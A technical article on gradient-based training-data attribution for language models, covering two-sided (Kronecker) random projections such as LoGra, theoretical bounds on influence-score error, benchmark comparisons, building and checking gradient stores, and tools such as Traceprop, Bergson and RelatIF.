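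The Kronecker fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform takes less computation. It randomly flips the signs of the entries on each side, applies a Fourier transform to each, and keeps k randomly chosen entries of the outer product. For a 4,096-wide square layer it needs 8,192 random signs, while the usual fast transform needs 16.8 million. Jin, Kolda and Ward (2020), in *Faster Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms via Kronecker Products*, proved that it preserves distances for arbitrary vectors. Malik and Becker (2019), in *Guarantees for the Kronecker Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform*, proved a different bound for vectors that are Kronecker products, which covers the gradient of one token but not the sum of token gradients over a sequence.

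In these proofs, too, the reduced randomness means that k must grow faster. For a dense projection, k must grow with the logarithm of the number of vectors. For a two-sided projection, Jin and colleagues needed k to grow with the cube of that logarithm, apart from smaller factors. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings with Kronecker Structure* (Bamberger, Krahmer and Ward, 2021) reduced the cube to a square and showed that, under mild assumptions, no smaller exponent is possible. Going from a million gradients to a billion therefore multiplies the required k by 2.25 for a two-sided projection, compared with 1.5 for a dense one.

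None of these bounds applies directly to LoGra, because the transform keeps scattered entries while LoGra keeps every combination of its k_in and k_out directions. The variance formula is more informative. For a single-token gradient with k_in = k_out, LoGra needs k ≈ 16/ε⁴ numbers to reach a relative error of ε, compared with 2/ε² for a dense projection. Halving the error therefore requires 16 times as many numbers, rather than four times as many. To match the 2.2% error of a dense projection to 4,096 numbers, LoGra would need about 8,200 dimensions per side, twice the width of the layer.

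### When projection preserves influence scores

Errors in lengths and dot products don't settle the matter for influence functions, because the curvature matrix goes through the projection as well. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, analyse the projected score

(P g_query)ᵀ (P H Pᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (P g_train)

where P is the projection matrix and H the curvature. Three of them also worked on GraSS.

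Without damping, the score is exact for all gradients in the range of H (the space of directions in which H has curvature) if P doesn't send any nonzero vector in that space to zero. Otherwise, no guarantee on the relative error is possible. P can meet this condition only if k is at least the rank of H. When H is a Kronecker product C_in ⊗ C_out and the projection is two-sided, each side must meet the condition separately, so k_in must be at least the rank of C_in and k_out at least the rank of C_out.

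Projecting each side separately requires stricter conditions than dense projection to preserve the scores exactly. Suppose 100 training examples have the same output gradient and 100 linearly independent activations. Their gradients span 100 dimensions, so a typical dense projection to 4,096 numbers preserves all the scores exactly. A 64-by-64 projection also produces 4,096 numbers, but it reduces the 100 activations to 64 dimensions and loses some of the differences between them.

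Damping relaxes the condition, since directions with little curvature no longer need to survive. The rank gives way to the effective dimension

d_λ(H) = Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ)

where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of H. Each direction counts for the share that damping leaves it. With eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ = 1, the four directions count as 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09, or about 2.5. The effective dimension is a property of the curvature matrix and differs from the effective rank r of a single gradient.

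For a two-sided projection, let α_max and β_max be the largest eigenvalues of C_in and C_out, and let f be the allowed probability of failure. The theorem requires, up to a constant factor,

k_in ≥ (d(C_in, λ/β_max) + log(1/f)) / ε²

k_out ≥ (d(C_out, λ/α_max) + log(1/f)) / ε²

where the second argument of d is the damping. An input direction with eigenvalue α belongs to pairs with eigenvalues up to α·β_max, so it matters unless even that value is small compared with λ. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − f, the error in the score of every pair of gradients g and g′ in the range of H is at most

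ε · √(gᵀH⁻¹g) · √(g′ᵀH⁻¹g′)

For the same guarantee, a dense projection needs k to be at least of the order of (d_λ(H) + log(1/f))/ε². The two-sided version multiplies two such requirements, so k grows with 1/ε⁴, as in the calculation for single tokens. Hu and colleagues attribute this growth to the separate requirements on the two sides rather than to a loose proof. The effective dimensions also multiply. If both sides have the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and λ is 100, each side has an effective dimension of 2.5. Their product is 6.2, while the effective dimension of the whole matrix is 4.7.

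The theorem assumes that the curvature is exactly a Kronecker product, as in K-FAC. EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues break this assumption, and Hu and colleagues leave that case open. The theorem doesn't cover LoGra either, because LoGra uses the full curvature of the projected gradients, which generally isn't a Kronecker product. The theorem for general curvature matrices doesn't apply to LoGra because it requires a projection with independent rows, which a two-sided projection doesn't have. The Kronecker theorem also requires the random entries to be independent within each side, which rules out LoGra's PCA initialisation, and λ to be no greater than α_max·β_max.

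A query may also have a component outside the range of H. The true score does not depend on this component, but projection can mix it with the rest of the query. Hu and colleagues call this mixing leakage. Their bound on leakage requires k to grow with the rank of H instead of its effective dimension. For two-sided projections, they prove the bound only for queries that are single outer products.

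The guarantee is also weak for individual scores. If H is the average of ggᵀ over the training gradients g, the average of gᵀH⁻¹g over the same gradients equals the rank of H. With 5,000 examples the rank can be 5,000, so an ε of 1% allows an error of about 50. The typical damped score of two random training examples is at most the square root of the effective dimension, or 10 if that dimension is 100. The theorem is more useful for deciding how k should scale with the damping than for guaranteeing a ranking.

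In experiments with two image datasets and three small models, the error started to fall once k reached the order of the effective dimension, and a k of 10 to 100 times that dimension was enough to approach the best attainable LDS. The damping with the smallest projection error didn't give the highest LDS. Strong damping makes the score easier to approximate but removes curvature information that helps predict retraining. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the damping λ first, with a large projection and a validation set, and then increasing k until it is well above the effective dimension. They used a sparse projection of the full gradient throughout, so the 1/ε⁴ dependence for two-sided projections is untested.

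### LoGra's answer is a larger projection

In practice, a two-sided projection can make up for its lower accuracy at equal k by using a much larger k, because it takes far less computation than a dense one. For a gradient with an effective rank of 16, projecting each side to 512 dimensions gives an error of 2.2%, the same as a dense projection to 4,096 numbers. For 512 tokens in a 4,096-wide layer, the two-sided projection takes about 2.3 billion multiplications, while the dense projection takes 77 billion.

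A larger k needs much more storage. With 512 dimensions per side instead of 64, k is 262,144 and the gradient store is 64 times as large, so LoGra's 3.5 TB for a billion tokens would become about 224 TB. A larger k therefore compensates for the projection's structure when GPU memory or arithmetic is the limit, but not when disk space is.

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with other methods in retraining tests with a small network on clothing images (FMNIST), ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT2 on WikiText. They used 128 dimensions per side, so k is up to 16,384 per layer.

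The brittleness test on images measured how many of 100 correctly classified test images the model got wrong after retraining with three seeds. For GPT2, it measured the rise in perplexity on 50 test sequences. The LDS used 100 random halves of the training data, with 5 to 20 runs per half.

LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above the gradient dot product and representation similarity. It also beat TRAK on the two image benchmarks. Choe and colleagues left TRAK out of the WikiText test because it had no public implementation for language modelling.

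These results don't show that a two-sided projection is as good as a dense one of the same size. Choe and colleagues credit LoGra's accuracy partly to its larger k, because the size of TRAK's projection matrix limits how large its k can be. TRAK also differs from LoGra in projecting the whole model's gradient at once, using a different model output and weighting each training example by how badly the model fits it, so its lower accuracy could have several causes.

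The FMNIST network receives one vector per example, so r is 1, and the formula gives an error of about 18% per layer with 128 dimensions on each side. A dense projection to 64 numbers would give about the same error. LoGra still came close to EK-FAC, which suggests that errors in length do limited damage when the curvature comes from the projected gradients. This fits the theorem for undamped scores, where a projection may distort lengths by any amount provided it doesn't lose any dimensions.

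### A comparison at equal k

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ran TRAK with both kinds of projection at the same total size. Their benchmark, CATT, fine-tunes the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so an answer can only come from the documents that state the fact. In the first task, each fact is that a made-up function always returns a certain made-up value, and the query is a question about the function's output, in wording that the documents stating the fact don't use. In the second task, the documents contain rules for sending objects to one of two queues, and the queries describe objects that the model hasn't seen.

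Each of the 50 facts has N supporting documents. The measure is recall, the share of a fact's N documents that appear among the N highest-ranked ones. When N is 50, a method ranks 2,500 candidates.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA and computed gradients only for its 130 million added weights, which belong to 496 matrices. LoGra's projection with 16 dimensions per side gives 256 numbers for each matrix, or 126,976 in total. They ran TRAK with this projection, with a dense projection to 126,976 numbers, and with one to 4,000 numbers, TRAK's published setting. The table shows recall on the function task, averaged over three training runs:

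| Projection | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4,000 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Dense, 126,976 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Two-sided, 126,976 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

At equal size, the dense projection is clearly better than the two-sided one except at N = 1, where they are about equal. The two-sided projection is much better than the small dense one. So on this task, as argued, structure reduces accuracy, but a larger k more than makes up for the loss.

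The three projections ranked in the same order on the queue task, but recall was poor for all of them, at 0.10 for the large dense projection, 0.07 for the two-sided one and 0.03 for the small dense one.

Leakage may explain why recall collapses with the small dense projection as N grows. In Hu and colleagues' bound, leakage scales with √(r/k), where r is the rank of the curvature matrix. This rank is at most the number of documents, which rises from 50 to 2,500. With 2,500 documents, √(r/k) is at most 0.79 for k = 4,000 and 0.14 for k = 126,976. The queries have an unfamiliar format, so part of their gradient probably lies outside the matrix's range. Yu and colleagues also used almost no damping for TRAK, which would increase leakage. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't be the only one, because recall also falls with the large projection.

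On one A100 GPU, computing and projecting the gradients of 500 documents took 12 minutes with dense projection and 9 minutes with LoGra's projection. The dense matrix for 126,976 numbers has about 16 trillion entries, but TRAK's software doesn't store it. LoGra's large savings apply to models with billions of trainable weights. For LoRA gradients of this size and a few thousand documents, dense projection is practical.

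On the same benchmark, Yu and colleagues also computed plain gradient dot products from both full gradients and LoGra's projected ones. With the loss that worked best, projection reduced recall from 0.99 to 0.93 on the function task and from 0.22 to 0.13 on the queue task. So projection loses a small share of recall when the right documents stand out and a much larger share when the differences in score are small.

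### Scores for single tokens

The two-sided form projects each token's activation and output gradient before summing, so the software can score each token separately. Recall for whole documents doesn't measure this advantage. A dense projection normally takes only the summed gradient as input. Because it is linear, it could in principle project each token's outer product separately, but for documents of 240 tokens this would take 240 dense projections per document instead of one.

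Yu and colleagues found that token scores matter because the evidence for a fact is often in a few tokens. Averaging over the whole document mixes these with hundreds of irrelevant ones, so the team tried scoring each document by the average of its ten highest token scores.

They also changed the loss. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. The alternative, negative log-odds, is −log(p/(1 − p)). For any single token the two gradients point in the same direction:

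cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the token's cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. After fine-tuning, the model is confident about the tokens that state the fact, so they contribute very little under cross-entropy. TRAK uses log-odds gradients, but it then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens to approximate cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues came across the effect when they removed this weight.

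The change had a far larger effect than the choice of projection. These are the recall figures on the function task, averaged over N:

| Method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LoGra | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

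Changing the loss accounts for almost all of the improvement here, and selecting tokens as well adds little. Token selection matters more in a harder version of the task, which adds one distractor per document. The distractor copies the format of the query and contains the right value but is about a different function. With log-odds, the gradient dot product has a recall of 0.05 on this version when it uses all tokens and 0.99 when it uses the top ten.

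Much of that gap is due to document length, however. The distractors have about 12 tokens and the real documents about 250, so averaging over all tokens favours the distractors. Adding up the token scores instead of averaging them already raises recall from 0.05 to 0.85.

With TRAK's document weight removed, the projections compare as follows:

| Projection and tokens | Functions | With distractors | Queues |
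|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 4,000, all tokens | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Dense 126,976, all tokens | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Two-sided 126,976, all tokens | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Two-sided 126,976, top ten | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

On the two function tasks, selecting tokens more than makes up for what the structure loses. On the queue task, it doesn't help.

Keeping token scores available in a gradient store would require storing each document's projected factors, which for a 240-token document would take up 30 times as much space here as the summed version. Yu and colleagues avoided this by passing over the documents a second time once the queries were known, which required about two and a half times as much computation overall. A store that sums over tokens can still benefit from the change of loss.

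CATT is a favourable setting for log-odds because the models saw each document between 4 and 200 times and had largely memorised the corpus, whereas a model in pretraining may see a document only once. Recall also differs from influence. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples, removed 11,522 of them, and retrained with up to eight seeds. Removing every example labelled as stating one of the 50 test facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 9 percentage points.

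Removing the same number of examples according to TRAK's ranking lowered accuracy by 8 points with the usual document weight and by 40 points without it. Using log-odds increased the drop from 30 to 44 points for EK-FAC and from 7 to 22 points for the gradient dot product. Selecting the top ten tokens as well changed these two results by at most 2 points. The benefit of log-odds therefore also appears after retraining, but token selection may help only CATT.

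### The missing retraining test

That retraining experiment used TRAK only with a dense projection to 4,000 numbers, so it doesn't compare projections. The LDS experiments with FactGraSS, LoRIF and EOGP compare two-sided projections with each other, with other compressed methods or with unprojected EK-FAC. None includes a dense projection of the same layers at the same k. GraSS tested a structured dense projection against sparse ones, but on image and music models and without LoGra. The CATT results are the only direct comparison of two-sided and dense projections at equal k among these experiments, and they measure retrieval with LoRA gradients and just 16 dimensions per side.

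A retraining test at equal k would be feasible on GPT2-small, because software can generate the dense matrices in pieces instead of storing them. Both projections would have to use the same curvature correction. Testing short and long sequences separately would also check the variance formula, which predicts the largest gap for gradients with a low effective rank.

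## Building a gradient store and checking its rankings

A gradient store for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes. Llama3-8B has 32 blocks with seven linear layers each, four for attention and three feed-forward. With 64 dimensions per side and half precision, the budget is:

```
linear layers            32 × 7            = 224
numbers per layer        64 × 64           = 4,096
numbers per example      224 × 4,096       = 917,504
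bytes per example        917,504 × 2       = 1.84 MB
1.9 million examples     1.9 M × 1.84 MB   = 3.5 TB
```

At roughly 520 tokens each, 1.9 million examples contain a billion tokens. Choe and colleagues also report 3.5 TB for a billion tokens, but they don't state how many layers they logged. If they logged the 96 feed-forward layers in their example code, in single precision and with examples of about 450 tokens, the gradients would take the same space. The curvature matrices for 224 layers add only 15 GB.

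An example takes 1.84 MB whether it has 50 tokens or 5,000, because the software sums over tokens before saving. The length of the examples therefore determines the size of the store. For a billion tokens:

| Tokens per example | Examples | Store |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.8 million | 14.3 TB |
| 512 | 1.95 million | 3.6 TB |
| 2,048 | 488,000 | 0.90 TB |
| 8,192 | 122,000 | 0.22 TB |

Longer chunks save space but make attribution less precise. A high score for an 8,192-token chunk means that something in a dozen or more pages of text matters, and a short relevant passage may not stand out in the chunk's summed gradient. If the software joins documents before cutting them, a chunk can also contain parts of unrelated texts. One compromise is to store long chunks and then recompute token scores for the highest-scoring ones. For the top 100 chunks of 8,192 tokens, this takes about three minutes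 at LoGra's logging speed, but it misses any relevant passage whose chunk ranked too low to be rescored.

Storing every token separately is rarely practical. Bergson, a library from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, has an option that saves one projected gradient per token, which would need 1.8 petabytes with this budget. Storing the projected factors for every token instead would still take 57 TB.

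### Recording gradients in a separate pass

LogIX, *dattri-LLM* and Bergson can all build the store by running the trained model over the training data with hooks attached. To keep the GPU busy, LogIX writes one batch of gradients to disk while the GPU works on the next. It can also keep the curvature statistics in ordinary memory and move each layer's matrix to the GPU only when the pass reaches that layer. When several GPUs share the work, each adds up its own statistics, and LogIX combines them once at the end.

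*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design and credits its two-sided projection to Pruthi and colleagues. The default is 16 dimensions per side, which makes the store a sixteenth of the size in the budget above. Users can combine the projection with a curvature matrix fitted to the projected gradients, which amounts to LoGra with random matrices. Bergson also works with FAISS, a nearest-neighbour library, so it supports the fast search that Pruthi and colleagues wanted when they multiplied the two sides together.

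If the user knows all the queries in advance, a store may be unnecessary. According to Bergson's *Gradient Collection* page, the library can hold the query gradients in memory, score each training gradient as it appears, and then discard it. This still takes a full pass over the data but almost no disk space, and the gradients don't have to be compressed.

### Traceprop

Traceprop, which Nautiyal published in September 2026, avoids the extra pass by recording projected gradients during LoRA fine-tuning. It keeps them in a buffer on the GPU and copies the buffer to CPU memory once, at the end of the run, so training doesn't wait for a transfer at every step.

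Traceprop also collects curvature statistics along the way. For each layer, it sums u_t u_tᵀ and v_t v_tᵀ, where u_t is the projected activation and v_t the projected output gradient. With eight dimensions per side, this gives two 8-by-8 matrices, which amount to K-FAC in the projected space. When a query arrives, Traceprop multiplies each stored gradient on both sides by the inverse square roots of these matrices. Damping each side on its own keeps the two corrections separate.

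Traceprop added 2.6% to training time on Pythia-1B, with 0.9 percentage points from recording and 1.7 from curvature. LogIX's default setup, which chooses its directions by PCA, added 148%, mostly because it needs a separate pass to find them. Traceprop's overhead was higher on Pythia-6.9B, where each step kept the CPU busy for about 45 milliseconds but the GPU for only 14. Launching hundreds of small operations seems to take most of the time. Nautiyal tried handling layers of the same shape together, which was 1.4 times faster in isolation but hardly changed the total.

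The evidence on accuracy comes from a much smaller model, a transformer trained from scratch with LoRA. Traceprop had an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX had 0.639, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Without curvature, Traceprop scored 0.586. A test with Pythia-160M on sentiment classification was uninformative because no method scored above about 0.07. Nobody has measured the accuracy of Traceprop's scores on the two larger models.

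### Gradients from moving weights

The LDS comparison used gradients computed at the finished model's weights, so it tests Traceprop's projection and curvature but not the effect of recording gradients while the weights change.

A gradient recorded at step j shows how the example pushed the weights at that moment. TracIn multiplies it by the query's gradient at the same step and by the learning rate η_j:

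Σ_j η_j g_query(w_j) · g_train(w_j)

If the query arrives after training, only its gradient at the final weights is available, and the score becomes

Σ_j η_j g_query(w_final) · g_train(w_j)

This combines gradients from two different models. The two formulas agree if the query's gradient changed little during training, which is more plausible for a short fine-tuning run than for pretraining. An influence function at the final checkpoint uses w_final for both gradients.

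Because the weights change during training, scores also depend on when the model saw an example. Losses are usually higher at the start of training, so early examples tend to have larger gradients. Some of this dependence may reflect real influence, but the dot product doesn't account for how later training changed the effect of each step. Data value embedding is designed to include that change. With LoRA, one of the two matrices usually starts at zero, so the other has no gradient at the first step and small gradients soon after.

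Saving the step number and learning rate with each gradient is therefore worthwhile. Bergson can also record gradients during training, at an estimated overhead of 17%, and optionally saves the step at which each example was used. An example that appears in three epochs has three gradients. Summing them saves space but makes it impossible to reweight the steps later.

Nautiyal compared gradients recorded during training with gradients from the final checkpoint in one fine-tuning run of GPT-2 on 1,000 sentences, using 500 retrained models as the reference. The plain dot product had an LDS of 0.087 with the recorded gradients and 0.031 with the final-checkpoint gradients. With TRAK's scoring, the values were 0.174 and 0.097. The recorded gradients did no worse in this run, but the standard deviations, between 0.05 and 0.07, are too large to establish that they are better.

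### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

It makes sense to run the whole procedure on a few hundred examples before building the full store. If one of them also serves as a query, its score against itself should equal the squared length of its stored gradient, apart from rounding. Once all the gradients are scaled to unit length, that example should rank first.

Comparing the projected scores with exact dot products shows how much the projection distorts them. The software can compute the exact dot products from each layer's unprojected factors. For a 4,096-wide square layer, the factors of a 512-token example take up 8.4 MB in half precision, so 300 training examples and 20 queries need 2.7 GB per layer and give 6,000 pairs of scores. When plotted against the exact scores, the projected scores should scatter around a straight line through the origin. This scatter is projection noise,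 but a bent line, or separate lines for different batches, indicates a bug. The sample should include some examples that closely match the queries, because most random pairs have dot products too small to distinguish from the noise.

You can measure the noise without any exact gradients by projecting a second time with new random matrices. Suppose the true dot product is s, and the two projections give a = s + e₁ and b = s + e₂. The errors are independent and average to zero, so the mean of (a − b)² is twice the variance of one error. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.81, each set has a correlation of about √0.81 = 0.9 with the exact scores.

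Comparing the scores from two random projections is a workable check for plain dot products but is less reliable for influence functions. If both projections are too small to keep the directions that matter, their scores can agree and still be wrong. Close agreement shows only that the random draw had little effect on the scores, while poor agreement is a clear reason to increase k.

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, use two independent projections to avoid bias when estimating squared dot products of gradients. They use these squares to estimate, before fine-tuning, how much to expect LoRA to change the weights. Squaring a noisy estimate of a dot product gives a result that is too large on average. If the true dot product is 3 and the error has a standard deviation of 2, the square averages 9 + 4 = 13. Multiplying the estimates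 from two independent projections gives 9 on average, because their errors are unrelated. In a controlled test with 48 dimensions per side, the final estimate was within about 10% of the exact calculation.

The second projection can also be worth storing. For a gradient with an effective rank of 1, averaging two 64-by-64 projections reduces the typical error in squared length from 25% to 18%. A single 90-by-91 projection, which takes about the same space, reduces it only to 21%. The advantage of two projections over one larger one shrinks as the effective rank grows.

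The next check, agreement with EK-FAC, takes more compute and also tests the curvature correction. Heo and colleagues found that this agreement tracked LDS closely on GPT-2. At the speeds Choe and colleagues measured for Llama3-8B on one A100, fitting EK-FAC to a million tokens takes about 50 minutes, and scoring 1,000 examples for 100 queries takes another 2.3 hours. Using a mixture of top-ranked and random examples makes the test harder than using random examples alone.

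Only retraining can show whether removing the top-ranked examples has the predicted effect. The simplest test is to train the model twice, once without the top-ranked data and once without an equal amount of randomly chosen data. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing random tokens raised it by 0.003. They ranked the tokens with MAGIC, which backpropagates the query's loss through the entire training run, so the result supports MAGIC rather than a compressed gradient store.

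They also compared several methods by LDS, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText and 400 retrained models:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar, 1,024 numbers per layer | 0.184 |

SOURCE approximates MAGIC's calculation from a few checkpoints. MAGIC's near-perfect score shows that training noise isn't what limits the other methods here. Bergson's trainer helps keep this noise low by giving removed examples a weight of zero, which leaves the data order and batch composition unchanged. According to Bergson's documentation, MAGIC takes the equivalent of three to five training runs. For a fine-tuning run that the user controls, MAGIC could therefore serve as a reference for a few queries when hundreds of retraining runs would take too much compute.

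Checking a store with planted examples is a weaker substitute for retraining. Nautiyal tested whether gradient scores could find mislabelled data. Scoring each example by its gradient's dot product with itself worked exactly as well as scoring it by the gradient's length, because the first is the square of the second. For finding a planted trigger, comparing internal representations worked better than any gradient method. A store can therefore pass such tests without being more useful than these simpler measures.

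### Common faults

Several mistakes produce plausible-looking scores without causing an error message:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Different projection matrices for training data and queries | Scores scatter around zero, and a training example used as a query doesn't find itself |
| Padding tokens in the sum | An example's gradient changes with the lengths of the other examples in its batch |
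| Averaged losses in place of summed ones | Gradients have the right direction, but their lengths are off by a factor that varies between batches or with example length |
| A weight matrix used more than once in a forward pass | Gradients from hooks and from ordinary backpropagation disagree in that layer only |
| Layers left out | The squared gradient lengths of the tracked layers add up to less than the whole model's |
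| Examples with very large gradients | The same few examples lead the rankings for unrelated queries |

Padding fills out the shorter sequences in a batch. If the loss ignores padding positions and the attention mask hides them from the real tokens, their output gradients are zero and they add nothing to G. If the loss includes them, short examples look alike because they all involve predicting padding. Even with a correct loss, the activations at padding positions aren't zero, so they can distort K-FAC's input statistics. The LogIX project's example code therefore passes the attention mask to the logger.

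An example's gradient can also depend on its batch even when the code is correct. According to Bergson's *Numerical Stability* page, some fast attention routines give inconsistent gradients for batched examples, and the library includes a test for this. Switching to full single precision and a plain attention routine tripled the time to build a store for OLMo-2-1B. Single precision with shortened numbers inside the matrix multiplications took 19% longer than the original setup and may be enough for many models.

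A mismatch between summed and averaged losses changes the ranking only if the scaling factor differs between training examples. Averaging over each example's own tokens divides the gradient of a 1,000-token example by 1,000 and that of a 100-token example by 100, which favours short examples. This may be deliberate, but the code should apply it consistently.

When a looped transformer uses a weight matrix several times, the layer's hooks run once per use. Software that keeps only the latest activations then pairs them with the wrong output gradients. It must also sum the contributions from all uses before taking dot products, or it omits the cross terms between uses. A matrix shared between the input embedding and the output layer requires the same summation.

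Most stores leave out some layers on purpose. The 224 layers in the budget contain 87% of Llama3-8B's weights. Nearly all the rest are in the input embedding and the output layer, with a few in the normalisation layers. The 224 layers' share of the gradient may be much lower, since Ran and colleagues estimate that the output layer alone typically holds about 30% of the gradient energy in large models. Stores for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward layers (the experts), can leave out far more. Bergson's *Limitations* page lists experts fused into one block of weights as unsupported, and the experts usually hold most of the weights in such models.

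### RelatIF and very large gradients

Choe and colleagues found that plain influence functions often ranked outliers with large gradients first. A few badly predicted tokens can make a sequence's gradient very large, and a large gradient tends to have large dot products with the gradients of many queries. A simple test is to collect the top ten examples for each of 100 unrelated queries. If 20 examples fill half of the 1,000 places, the gradient norm probably has too much effect on the ranking.

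For their large models, they used a variant of RelatIF, a method that Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite introduced in 2020. It divides each score by the square root of the training example's self-influence, which is the influence score of the example on itself:

relative score = g_queryᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g_train / √(g_trainᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹g_train)

In terms of half-whitened gradients, with u for the query and t for the training example, the score u·t becomes u·t/|t|. For a given query, this ranks the examples by the cosine of the angle between u and t. TrackStar's final scaling to unit length has the same effect on its own scores. Take a query with u = (1, 0):

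```
              t          u·t     |t|     relative score
example A   (3,  1)       3      3.2         0.95
example B   (6, 18)       6     19.0         0.32
```

Example B has the higher influence score, but most of its gradient has nothing to do with the query. RelatIF puts A first.

Dividing by the square root of the self-influence also compares a training example's effect on the query's loss with its typical effect on the losses of the training data. Without damping, giving the example a small extra weight ε changes the loss of training example i by −ε·g_iᵀH⁻¹g_train. When H is the average of g_i g_iᵀ, the mean square of these changes over the training data is ε²·g_trainᵀH⁻¹g_train, which is ε² times the self-influence.

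The correction needs only one extra number per example, or less than 8 MB for the whole store. But example B does have the larger predicted effect on the query, so the uncorrected scores are the right ones for predicting the result of removing data. The correction suits a search for examples that relate specifically to the query. It can also favour examples that the model already predicts almost perfectly, because their gradients are tiny and dividing by their length magnifies rounding errors. Storing the self-influence values separately from the gradients makes both rankings available.

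RelatIF doesn't help when a few tokens dominate the query's own gradient. Choe and colleagues asked Pythia-1.4B to continue a sentence about American healthcare, and its continuation ended in a garbled web address. Two of the three top-ranked training examples were long lists of image links. The researchers suspect that the address dominated the query's gradient. Leaving the address out of the query's loss would be a simple test.
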